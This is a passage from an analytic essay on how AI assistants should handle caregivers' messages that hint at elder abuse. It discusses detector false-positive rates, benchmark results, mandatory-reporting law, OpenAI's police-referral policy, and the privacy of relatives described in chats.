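Suppose a developer builds a detector that flags caregivers who may be abusing someone, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These figures are invented and far better than those of the Elder Abuse Suspicion Index. The table shows the results the detector would give for 1,000 caregivers at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence of abuse | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
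|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 of 20 cases | 98 of 980 others | 16% |
| 11% | 99 of 110 cases | 89 of 890 others | 53% |
| 34% | 306 of 340 cases | 66 of 660 others | 82% |

At a prevalence of 11%, nearly half of the flagged caregivers would have done nothing abusive. At 2%, the share would be about five in six, because a 10% error rate among the 980 caregivers who are not abusive produces 98 false flags, and there are only 20 real cases to find. The 34% row is close to Cooper's figure for significant abuse. At that prevalence, most flags would be correct, but many would concern a caregiver who sometimes shouts.

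The 11% figure is also a share of older people, not of conversations with an assistant. A caregiver who mistreats her father may have forty conversations about his tablets and his pension and mention the mistreatment in one of them. Abusive relatives may avoid the subject or never use an assistant, while people worried about their own behaviour may write about it often. Nobody can infer from a survey of older people what share of conversations contains evidence of abuse, but it could easily be below 2%.

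Checking a caregiver's every conversation raises the chance of a false flag. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of innocent conversations and its errors are independent, an innocent caregiver who has 20 conversations has an 88% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). In practice the errors would be correlated, so the chance would be lower, but frequent users would still be more likely to be falsely flagged than others.

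A flag that is correct 16% of the time can justify asking a tactful question, but it can't justify an accusation or a report to the authorities, who may have legal duties once they receive a report. The calculation matters much less when a caregiver states plainly what he did, for example that he hit his father this morning.

### Tests of language models

*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models handle risks to older people. Its dataset contains 6,498 labelled prompts and 3,906 labelled responses. Ten models were given the same 500 unsafe prompts, and a response passed only if it named the risk and avoided helping with anything harmful. Seven of the ten failed on more than half of the prompts. Failure rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, with GPT-5.1 at 43.8%. The models all date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

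Most failing responses met only one of the two requirements. Many models could recognise risks that they then handled badly. When Fan and colleagues asked whether each prompt was safe, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95.2% as unsafe, but only 45.0% of its ordinary responses passed.

Abuse is only part of what GrandGuard covers. Its 13 categories of risk include neglect, financial manipulation, manipulative control and sexual exploitation, but also falls, bad medical advice, suicide and political persuasion. No category is specifically about a relative hitting or restraining someone. The published failure rates combine all the categories, so they don't show how well any model handles abuse.

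The speakers include caregivers, since the instructions for generating prompts allowed a caregiver to speak for the older person. In one example, the speaker asks for help convincing an elderly father to transfer his savings quickly "before he changes his mind". But Fan and colleagues don't report results for caregivers separately, and most of their examples are requests for help with something risky. Ana's message (c) is different because she is describing something she already does.

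These scores are also a limited measure of how well a model detects abuse, because all 500 prompts in the main test were unsafe. A model that warned every user about everything could have passed every time. Fan and colleagues also tested separate safety filters on a mix of safe and unsafe prompts, about half of them unsafe. The best filter caught 96.3% of the unsafe prompts, and 96.1% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of the prompts had been unsafe, about a third of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

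Another of their filters applies a written policy that classes any request about making a financial, medical or legal decision as unsafe if it concerns someone with dementia, unless the user only wants information. That may be sensible when the user is the person with dementia, but it would also flag requests about much of caregivers' ordinary work.

Research on children offers a comparison. In *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, Moon, Jin and colleagues describe CACAD, a Korean system they built to interview a child and then assess whether the conversation indicates neglect or emotional, physical or sexual abuse. Its assessments matched the counsellors' on all four types in 90.7% of 321 counselling records. The counsellors had identified some form of abuse in nearly half of the records, so always answering "no abuse" would have been right in 53.3%.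 Abuse is presumably far less common in caregivers' conversations. More importantly, the children were speaking for themselves and answering questions about abuse. Even so, Moon and colleagues warn that text leaves out crying, pauses and tone of voice.

Neither study measured whether an assistant notices abuse that a caregiver mentions in passing. RubRIX, the marking scheme for answers to caregivers, counts missed signs of neglect as a fault, but another model makes that judgement from the same text. A better test would use caregivers' messages about cases that professionals had investigated, and would include plenty of harmless ones.

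### Ana's locked door

Ana has said that she locks the door, but her reasons and the effect on Ruth are unclear. Ruth may have fallen on the stairs or walked out into the street. She may have hit Ana, or Ana may be desperate for one unbroken night. Ana might also be punishing her. Less probably, Ruth asked for the lock because she is afraid of burglars, and she can open it herself.

If Ruth can't open the door, the lock is dangerous whatever Ana's reason. Ruth couldn't escape a fire or get to the toilet, and she might lie on the floor for hours after a fall. She may also wake up frightened and not remember why she can't get out. The assistant can therefore give safety advice before it knows why Ana started:

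> You may be locking the door to keep your mother safe, but if she can't open it, she couldn't get out in a fire or reach the toilet. Could you leave it unlocked tonight? A bell on the handle would wake you if she got up, and you can buy a proper door alarm tomorrow. Would anything make it unsafe to leave it unlocked, such as the stairs? What does she do when she finds it locked?

The last two questions matter most. If Ana says that Ruth heads straight for the stairs or becomes violent, a bell isn't enough, and somebody else may need to stay with them tonight. If nobody can, Ana should call an out-of-hours service, or the emergency services if either of them is in immediate danger. Ruth's reaction to the lock is the best available evidence of how it affects her, although the account of that reaction is Ana's.

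The longer-term aim is to remove the reason for the lock. A doctor could check whether pain, an infection or a medicine is waking Ruth, and an occupational therapist could look at the stairs and the route to the toilet. A paid carer on some nights would let Ana sleep. A recording of Ana's voice could also tell Ruth to go back to bed if she opens the front door. The Swedish professionals were divided on that idea for John, with 13 of 37 calling it good or possibly useful.

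The lock would look much less serious if Ana says that Ruth can open the door from inside, or that she started locking it last week after a fall and is relieved to hear of an alternative. It would be far more worrying if Ruth bangs on the door and cries, if she is shut in from six in the evening until morning, or if Ana locks her in after arguments. Unexplained bruises or a refusal to let anyone visit would add to the concern. In those cases, the assistant should tell Ana plainly that Ruth is being harmed and that someone needs to see her in person, and help Ana make the call.

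The assistant should also consider the lock together with Ana's other messages. She has shouted at Ruth, and she wants a sedative for Ruth so that she can sleep herself. Any one of these could come from an exhausted daughter who means well, but together they suggest that Ruth's nights are getting worse and that Ana is running out of ways to cope.

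## Duties to report abuse and whether reporting helps

If Ana told a visiting nurse that she locks Ruth's bedroom door at night, the nurse might have to tell the authorities. Most American states require health professionals to make a report when they suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a vulnerable adult, a duty known as mandatory reporting. A company whose AI assistant receives the same message could also pass it on. Whether the company should do so depends partly on whether reports help the people they concern.

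### What happens to an American report

Reports normally go to Adult Protective Services (APS), the state and local agencies that investigate abuse of older or dependent adults. Kohn, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mandated Reporting of Elder Abuse*, describe the usual procedure. If the nurse reported Ana, it would run roughly like this:

1. APS screens the report, checking whether Ruth falls within its authority and whether another agency should take the case. In 2020, APS accepted 62.3% of reports for investigation.
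2. An investigator looks into whether abuse or neglect has occurred, whether Ruth is at risk and what might help. APS may already offer services at this stage, to Ana as well as to Ruth.
3. If the investigator finds abuse or neglect, APS records the report as "substantiated".
4. APS may then draw up a plan of services for Ruth, and may refer the case to the police if it involves a possible crime.

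A victim who has the capacity to decide can usually refuse services. Ruth could turn down a day centre if she understood what she was refusing. If she didn't, APS might provide some services without her consent or recommend guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to make decisions for her. Practice varies even within a state, because counties or cities often run the programmes.

### Who has to report

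Anyone may report suspected abuse to APS. Kohn and colleagues count 16 states that require everyone, or nearly everyone, to do so. Their footnote cites 17 statutes, apparently because it includes South Carolina, which they also count among the states with narrower duties. Another 32 states require health professionals to report, and most of these also require it of social workers and the police. The laws in New York and Pennsylvania are much narrower and mainly cover officials and care service staff.

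Relatives can have a duty to report too. In a state where everyone must report, Luis would have to call APS if he had good reason to think Ana was neglecting their mother. Read literally, some of these laws would require Ana to report herself. Most of the other states place a duty on people who provide care, but 14 of them limit it to paid carers.

A minority of states protect anyone above a certain age, while most protect only adults with a disability or a similar limitation. Ruth's dementia would probably qualify her in either kind of state. Nearly all states require a report of past abuse even when it can't happen again, for instance because the abuser has died. Prosecutions for failing to report are rare. One study found four charges in Iowa over about ten years; three were dismissed and one ended in a fine.

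Wisconsin leaves more to professional judgement. Professionals there must report abuse only if the older person asks them to, if she faces an imminent risk of serious injury, death, sexual assault or significant property loss and can't make an informed judgement about reporting it, or if the suspected abuser puts someone else at similar risk. They may still choose not to report if they believe it would not be in her best interests, provided they record their reasons.

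England puts the main legal duty on the local authority. Under section 42 of the Care Act 2014, a council must make enquiries, or have someone else make them, if it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult with care needs is being abused or neglected, or is at risk of it, and can't protect themselves because of those needs. No general law requires Ana's neighbour to tell the council about the lock, although a nurse's employer or professional code may require the nurse to raise it. This spares witnesses a general duty to report, but the council can't act on suspicions it never hears about.

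### What research on mandates has found

Kohn and colleagues searched for every empirical study of how American reporting mandates affect the agencies that receive reports, the people reported on, and the reporters, and found very few.

| Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of reports | Two studies found an increase and three found no significant effect |
| Investigations | More common in states with mandates |
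| Share of reports that APS substantiates | Four studies found no significant change |
| Older people's safety and wellbeing | No direct evidence |
| Acceptance of services | Limited and contradictory |

The evidence on reporting rates is even weaker than a count of five studies suggests. One of the two positive studies compared six-month periods before and after Washington State's law took effect in 1985. Reports almost doubled, but the study couldn't show whether the increase lasted. The other suggested that publicity and training might explain part of the effect. Kohn and colleagues count a survey of Alabama emergency departments among the three negative studies, although they acknowledge that its design could not establish a mandate's effect.

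They also cite research on child abuse in Western Australia, where reports tripled after a mandate and then stayed steady at the higher level for the rest of the study. They take this levelling off as a sign that the effect of a mandate may not last, but it looks more like a lasting increase.

If a mandate brings in more reports and APS substantiates the same share of them, the number of substantiated cases rises. In the Washington study, APS substantiated about 18% of cases over the two periods combined. At that rate, 100 reports would yield 18 substantiated cases, and 190 would yield about 34. Kohn and colleagues write that there is no good evidence that the number of substantiated cases increases, but the studies they cite mostly measured the share of reports that were substantiated.

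Finding more abuse is useful only if the response helps, and Kohn and colleagues have a stronger argument on this point. They found no study that directly tested whether mandates make older people safer. In a separate study of victims who received APS services, nearly half did not report feeling any safer, and about 30% did not report being satisfied. It is encouraging that a slight majority felt safer, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have felt safer without the services.

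Reports can also lead to outcomes that many older people dread, such as the move into a care home that Ruth always said she would refuse. Of 211 APS clients in two New Jersey counties, 74 (35%) moved into nursing homes or other institutions. In Wisconsin in 2022, guardianship referrals followed 7% of abuse reports and protective placements followed 5%. These figures don't show that reporting caused unnecessary moves. Someone whose daughter can no longer cope may need a care home whether or not anyone calls APS, and the New Jersey study did not establish whether help at home would have been enough.

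The review shows that nobody knows whether mandates do more good than harm. Several of the studies are more than twenty years old, and APS may work differently now. Better research is possible. Economists studied a rule by American regulators that let brokers freeze suspicious transactions on older clients' accounts, and found about 5% less fraud and bankruptcy in places where the rule was in force than in places where it wasn't. Nobody has made a similar comparison for reporting mandates. Kohn and colleagues think repeal is unlikely, so they recommend research of this kind and laws closer to Wisconsin's.

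### The case for mandates and the fear of them

The best argument for a mandate is that some victims, perhaps including Ruth, can't ask for help. Witnesses have reasons to stay silent, such as the extra work or the risk of losing a patient's trust. A mandate gives them a reason to act and lets a nurse tell an angry family that she had no choice. It may also reduce bias, because professionals who must report every suspicion have less room to excuse the families they like.

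Kohn and colleagues quote a brief from the national association for Adult Protective Services (APS), which acknowledges the limited evidence but finds that APS professionals "for the most part are strongly in support of mandatory reporting". Their experience deserves weight because they meet people whom nobody would otherwise have found. But they don't meet families who avoided a doctor or social worker for fear of being reported, so they are poorly placed to judge how much harm this does.

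A caregiver might reasonably fear that admitting to one bad night could lead to an investigation and separate her from her mother. The evidence that such fears keep families away from services is thin. In one survey of 336 Alabama physicians, 29% thought reporting would damage their relationships with patients, and half of the 20 physicians in a later study had similar worries. Both findings reflect what doctors expected and do not show whether families avoided services.

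Fear of a report could matter more for an assistant than for a nurse. A visiting nurse may see the lock herself, while the assistant knows about it only because Ana mentioned it. If Ana expects a report, she may ask only about sleep, and then the assistant can't warn her about the fire risk or suggest a door alarm.

### Whether an assistant or its operator must report

An assistant is not a legal person, so it can't owe a duty to report abuse. The company that runs it, or an employee who reads a conversation, possibly could, depending on how the state's law is worded. Texas and Florida place the duty on a "person", a word that often includes companies in American statutes. Indiana and Utah place it on "an individual", which more naturally means a human being. It isn't clear how a court would apply either word to an AI company.

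Most of these laws also require knowledge or reasonable suspicion. A company might argue that it suspected nothing because only software had processed Ana's message. That argument would be much weaker if an employee had read a flagged conversation about an old woman whose son was hitting her. But if human review created the duty, companies would have a reason to review fewer conversations. A court would also have to decide which state's law applied, since Ruth, the reviewer and the company might be in different places.

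If a court held that automated processing was enough to trigger the duty to report, the company would have to report every reasonable suspicion, including suspicions of past abuse that could not recur. OpenAI estimates that users send 40 million messages a week about someone else's health. If one in 10,000 led to a report, APS would receive about 4,000 extra reports a week. Abuse is probably rare in caregivers' conversations, so many of these reports would be mistaken, and APS is already short of money. Applying a universal duty to AI companies would probably harm the people it was meant to protect.

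Products connected to a clinic, such as CareHeroes, are different because they pass information from caregivers to clinicians, whom most states already require to report abuse. A doctor who read in such an app that a daughter was locking her mother in would have much the same duty as one who heard it in person, and caregivers should know this before they write anything in the app.

### The Tarasoff duty

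A therapist's duty to protect people other than the patient is another model. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, asks whether this duty should extend to AI companies. It comes from a California case about Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient who told his clinicians he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he later killed her.

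The California Supreme Court held that therapists who conclude, or should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect any likely victim they can reasonably identify. A California therapist can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. According to Lior, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit them to disclose threats, and four do neither.

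Lior favours a narrow duty to protect for AI companies. Like a therapist, a company may know of a danger that nobody else knows about. It generally has weaker duties of confidentiality than a therapist, so disclosure would conflict less with its other obligations. Many companies already flag dangerous conversations. The duty would also let courts ask whether people at the company acted reasonably, without first settling whether a chatbot is a defective product.

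The argument from confidentiality is less convincing than the others. Users may still expect privacy even though legal protection is weak, and Ana may tell an assistant something she would hide from her doctor.

Lior also raises serious objections. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and a company's reviewers may know less about it than therapists do. Because violent language is common online, many warnings would be false. Often there is no identifiable victim to warn. A broad duty could encourage companies to watch millions of users and give governments access to what they find. It could also encourage companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn of a danger, although Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence.

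Some of these objections are weaker in caregiving. The possible victim is usually obvious, because the user is writing about his father or wife. But the harm often involves no threat of future violence. A duty based on predicting an attack might never apply to a man who leaves his wife in a wet bed every night.

### OpenAI's threshold and Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's reporting policy has focused on violence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes an earlier version, under which software sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could contact the police if a user posed an imminent threat. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing users' privacy.

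In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in British Columbia, over disturbing conversations. Staff considered telling the authorities but decided the conversations didn't meet the company's threshold, which Lior describes as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, two at home and six at a school, and then herself.

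OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Under the revised policy set out in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers can find such a risk even if the user hasn't stated a target, method and time, and mental health experts advise on hard cases. OpenAI also announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support.

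On 30 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, and said ChatGPT would soon be able to end conversations with users who kept fixating on hurting someone. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say which countries the referrals concerned, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without the outcomes, readers can't tell from the total whether the referral threshold is too high or too low.

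In one case that OpenAI cited, Brazilian police arrested a farmer after the company passed on conversations in which he had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody, and a court order now bars him from approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the threat wasn't real, a father was jailed and kept from his son because of an incomplete record.

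The law is unsettled. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI in California for negligence, and British Columbia filed its own suit in September, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). That month OpenAI asked to move the families' cases to British Columbia courts. *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" in arguments that became public on 7 December. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those refusals may be relevant to whether ChatGPT helped the attacker, but they don't settle whether the company should have told anyone.

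Tumbler Ridge is a strong reason to examine OpenAI's old threshold, but one terrible case can't show what the threshold should be. Working that out would also require knowing how many other users had similar conversations and hurt nobody.

### Why the rule fits neglect badly

A rule about imminent violence would cover a caregiver who writes that he is about to smother his wife, and might cover one who hit his father this morning and is still angry. It fits most neglect poorly, because there is often no moment when the danger becomes imminent. A mother may lose a little weight every week, or develop pressure ulcers while her son insists that she is fine. Financial exploitation may involve no physical danger, although it can leave an old man without money for food.

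The police may be needed when someone is in immediate danger, but they are also often the wrong people to call, because they can't provide a night carer or teach a daughter to lift her mother safely. APS can at least arrange services. OpenAI's April policy mentions the police, parents of teenage users and trusted contacts, but no adult protection agency. A trusted contact could help an exhausted caregiver, but could put the care recipient at risk if the caregiver has named a relative who is helping to hide the abuse.

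Lowering the threshold to any risk of harm would set it too low. Ana's locked door poses a serious fire risk, and so would many other arrangements that tired families make. Wisconsin's test is a better starting point because it includes major financial loss and takes into account whether the victim can judge the risk for herself. But it still requires imminence for physical harm, and it relies on a professional who may be able to ask the older person what she wants, while a reviewer who reads Ana's messages can't ask Ruth.

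Child protection shows how much reporting by online services depends on a clear legal category. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and software can recognise known images. No general federal law requires reports of elder abuse at home, and software cannot detect it by comparing a caregiver's message, such as one mentioning a locked door, with a list of known crimes.

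### Choosing a response

An assistant can respond to a worrying message without anyone making a report. Any such response can fail, either because the suspicion is wrong or because the response is too weak for a real case of abuse.

| Response | Who may be harmed if the suspicion is wrong | Who may be harmed if the abuse is real |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what happened | The caregiver, who may feel accused and stop confiding | The care recipient, if the caregiver lies or stops replying |
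| Giving a helpline | Few people, though a wrong number wastes the caregiver's effort | The care recipient, if the caregiver never calls |
| Urging respite | The care recipient, if a strange carer or a stay away from home distresses her | The care recipient, if the abuse has nothing to do with tiredness |
| Human review | Everyone in the conversation, who loses some privacy | The care recipient, if the reviewer dismisses the case |
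| Outside report | The caregiver, who may face an investigation, and the care recipient, who may lose her help or her home | The care recipient, if the abuser retaliates or the agency does nothing |

Asking the caregiver questions is usually the best first step, because asking by mistake does little harm and the answers help with every later choice. The assistant can suggest a helpline in the same message. It can also suggest respite when the caregiver is exhausted, but this must not replace a warning about what is happening to the other person. All three responses depend on the caregiver's cooperation, so they will do little for a woman whose husband hurts her on purpose and does not want to stop.

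For such cases, a company needs trained reviewers and a way to contact an outside agency. A report seems justified when the user plainly describes serious harm that is continuing or likely to recur, the victim probably can't get help herself, and a reviewer has read enough of the conversation to rule out fiction or an obvious misunderstanding. The report should go to the police if the danger is immediate, and otherwise to APS or its local equivalent. The reviewer should be more cautious when the user accuses someone else. If Luis wrote that Ana was starving their mother, he might be right, or he might want control of the house. The assistant could tell him how to contact APS, whose investigators can visit Ruth and hear from Ana.

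Ana's message about the lock doesn't meet that standard, because she hasn't said whether Ruth can open the door. If her answers show that Ruth is trapped and frightened every night, Ana can still make the call herself. In the United States, she can phone APS and ask what help is available for both of them.

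## Privacy of the people who are discussed

Most of a caregiver's messages give a company information about somebody else, though few will lead to a report to the authorities. In message (d), Ana pastes in Luis's messages and Ruth's medical letter and asks for a reply to send to Luis. Neither her brother nor her mother has agreed to this. Ana can't get useful help without describing the people involved, so the practical problem is how much to share and what the company does with the information.

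### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, proposed in 2004, holds that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone first shared it. Under this theory, a doctor can tell Ana, but not a neighbour, about Ruth's incontinence. This account is more useful here than the common view of privacy as secrecy, because Ana washes and dresses her mother, so Ruth's illness can't be a secret from her.

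*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, lists the theory's five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it was shared (the "transmission principle"). Message (d) passes on two sets of information.

| | Ruth's medical letter | Luis's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ruth | Luis, and Ruth where he mentions her |
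| Sender | Her doctor, and now Ana | Luis, and now Ana |
| Recipient | Ruth and Ana, and now a company | Ana, and now a company |
| Type | Diagnosis, medicines, medical history | Money, opinions, his own troubles |
| Terms | For use in Ruth's care | Between brother and sister, with nothing said about passing them on |

The recipient has changed in both columns, which is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that Ana did wrong. She could show the letter to a pharmacist without breaking the terms on which the doctor wrote it, and an assistant that explains Ruth's medicines does a similar job. But a pharmacist has a professional duty of confidentiality and doesn't use customers' letters to improve a product, so the comparison holds only as far as the company treats the letter the same way.

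The theory also helps with choosing details. Suppose Luis wants to cut Ruth's day centre from three days a week to one because her savings are running down. He adds that he has lost his job and that his marriage is in trouble. The letter gives Ruth's diagnosis, her medicines, her hospital number, her incontinence and a depression she had thirty years ago. Ana could get a good reply with far less:

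> My mother has moderate dementia and my brother manages her money. He wrote, "We can't afford three days at the day centre any more." She's much calmer on the days she goes, and I can't manage the extra days alone. He's under a lot of strain himself. Please help me write a short reply that doesn't start a fight.

Ruth's diagnosis stays in the message because it affects what a sensible reply would be, and because the doctor disclosed it for her care and Ana is using it for that purpose. If Ana were asking whether two of Ruth's medicines were safe together, Ruth's full medicine list and perhaps a kidney test result would belong in the message too, but her past depression and hospital number still would not.

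Ana should be more careful about sharing Luis's messages. He was writing to his sister, the reply is meant to change his mind, and she could easily ask him before passing on anything personal. His marriage is irrelevant to the day centre. But if she leaves out his words altogether, the assistant will have only her paraphrase, which may make him sound worse than he was if she is angry. Quoting the sentence she is answering is a reasonable compromise.

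The reply to Luis also passes on information. If the assistant has the whole letter, it might mention Ruth's incontinence to strengthen Ana's case. Luis may need to know what Ruth's care costs, but she might hate for her son to read the reason.

### What happens to the letter

Once Ana presses send, OpenAI stores her message. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026, version dated 18 May), ChatGPT conversations stay in the account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them within 30 days. It makes exceptions for safety and legal reasons, and for material it has already separated from the account to improve its models. Deleting the chat may therefore not remove every copy of what Ana pasted.

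In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues analysed 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default, though for Amazon they relied on a notice in the chatbot. Anthropic required users to opt in until autumn 2025. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the new arrangement as using chats "if you choose to allow us to". Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, and says it won't use deleted conversations for future training.

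In the documents that King and colleagues read, only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training. Anthropic has since said that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. A future model is unlikely to reproduce Ruth's letter for a stranger, because the letter would be one of an enormous number of training documents. Storage and human review seem to be more realistic risks to her.

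In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations. Reviewed chats can remain for up to three years after the user deletes them. Google (2026) warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but a caregiver who followed this warning strictly could hardly ask about her mother's health. Separating a chat from the user's account doesn't remove the names in it. King and colleagues cite journalists who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the journalists identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

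Christakis also found that at least two providers can train on a whole conversation after a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Ana might opt out to protect Ruth and then undo that by rating a helpful answer.

Memory carries information from one chat into another. If ChatGPT stores the fact that Ana asked about blood-pressure tablets, it could later treat Ruth's prescription as Ana's. Memory can also affect advertising. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts on its free and cheapest plans in the United States, with personalisation on by default. According to Christakis, OpenAI can use past chats and stored memories to choose adverts.

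OpenAI gives more protection to medical records that users connect through its Health feature. In its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, the company promises not to train its main models on synced records or use them to target adverts. The promise doesn't cover a letter pasted into an ordinary chat. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may also train on conversations that refer to connected records. This changed within a year, because *Introducing ChatGPT Health* had promised at the feature's launch in January that conversations in Health would not train those models. Users' older Health chats do keep their separate memory. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), a privacy advocate says that each company sets its own rules for health data.

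### What users expect

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their personal finances. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private.

Each person also judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody else received their ChatGPT conversations. They found the sharing more acceptable if they had consented, if the data were anonymous or if someone had removed identifying details. Neither the recipient (a hospital or a technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) made a detectable difference. This is hard to reconcile with contextual integrity, which implies that recipients and purposes matter a lot. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them.

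All the scenarios in the survey concerned the respondents' own conversations, so they were reassured by their own consent as users. We don't know how they would feel about being discussed in a relative's chat. Ana's agreement to ChatGPT's terms could satisfy every safeguard in the survey even if nobody asked for Ruth's consent.

### Research on the people outside the conversation

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were organised around one user but came to involve other people. They found five ways in which this happens:

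- Several people use the same assistant or account.
- One person's assistant contacts or negotiates with somebody else.
- Separate users depend on the same stored data behind the scenes.
- Information about a person who isn't a user arrives in messages, documents or email.
- A microphone or camera picks up people nearby.

Ana's message is an example of the fourth. An assistant with access to her email and calendar could learn more without her pasting anything. Chen and colleagues describe research in which such assistants combined scattered details to infer sensitive facts about people the user knew. An assistant might infer Luis's illness from a few cancelled visits and a forwarded receipt before he has told his sister.

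The review groups the resulting risks into five kinds: confusing who said what, moving information across personal boundaries, coordinating groups badly, losing track of whose instructions count, and damaging relationships. Shared accounts can lead to the last of these. In one of the studies, people left out sensitive details or deleted their history because others on the account might look, and private prompts about a disagreement could be used in a confrontation. If Ana and Luis shared a subscription, he could read her complaints about him and everything she wrote about Ruth's nights.

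Chen and colleagues counted 118 risks, 94 of them supported by the studies' own evidence. Researchers had tested a response to 32, only proposed one for 70, and offered none for the other 16. The consent tools they had tested crop video or filter out bystanders' voices, but someone described in text needs a different kind of protection.

Caregivers hardly feature in this research. Only 7 of the risks arose in healthcare or care settings and 6 in households (a risk could belong to more than one setting). Of the 123 roles the reviewers recorded for other people involved, just 8 belonged to people who, like Ruth, appeared only in somebody's data, though in caregiving that is presumably the usual role. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, these figures measure how much attention researchers have paid to the problems, not how often they occur.

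### What the law covers

American health privacy law protects Ruth's letter while her doctor holds it, but usually doesn't once Ana has it. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and most healthcare providers, according to *A Health Care Provider's Guide to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* from the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

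These organisations may talk to relatives. Ohio State University's *What about sharing PHI with a family member?* explains that a clinician can share what is directly relevant to a relative's part in the patient's care or in paying for it. If the patient is available and has capacity, she must agree or have a chance to object, or the clinician must reasonably infer that she doesn't object. If she is incapacitated, the clinician may share relevant information when this seems to be in her best interests. Ruth's doctor could therefore explain her sleeping problems to Ana and her bills to Luis, but would ordinarily have no reason to tell either of them about her depression thirty years ago.

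HIPAA doesn't bind Ana, because she is not a provider or an insurer, and it usually doesn't bind a consumer chatbot either. It can apply to a technology company that handles records for a hospital or insurer, normally under a contract called a business associate agreement. OpenAI sells clinical products that support HIPAA compliance, but its *Health in ChatGPT* makes clear that the consumer feature doesn't come with such an agreement. An app that a clinic provides, such as CareHeroes, may well be covered.

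Other American laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further. It generally lets a company collect health data only with the consent of the person the data concern, or as needed for a service that person requested. Ruth neither consented nor requested a service, so the Act might help her if she lived in Washington. OpenAI acknowledges in its health notice that the Act may apply to some of what users provide, but it isn't settled how a court would treat a letter that a daughter pasted in.

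The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data, with some exceptions. The exception for a "purely personal or household activity" probably covers Ana when she asks for help with a family message, but it might not if she published the chat. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's highest court held that putting information about other people on a public web page fell outside the exception. Caregivers can also publish chats by accident. Tran and colleagues mention ChatGPT conversations that appeared in Google searches in 2025 after users had inadvertently shared them.

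The household exception doesn't cover the company, since the GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to businesses that provide the means for household use. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives the company's contract with the user as the legal basis for answering prompts. Under the GDPR, a contract can justify using someone's data only if that person is a party to it, and Ruth isn't. OpenAI would need another basis for using her data, such as its legitimate interests, and a further ground for using her health data, which get special protection. Ana's consent can't supply that ground unless she has authority to consent for her mother.

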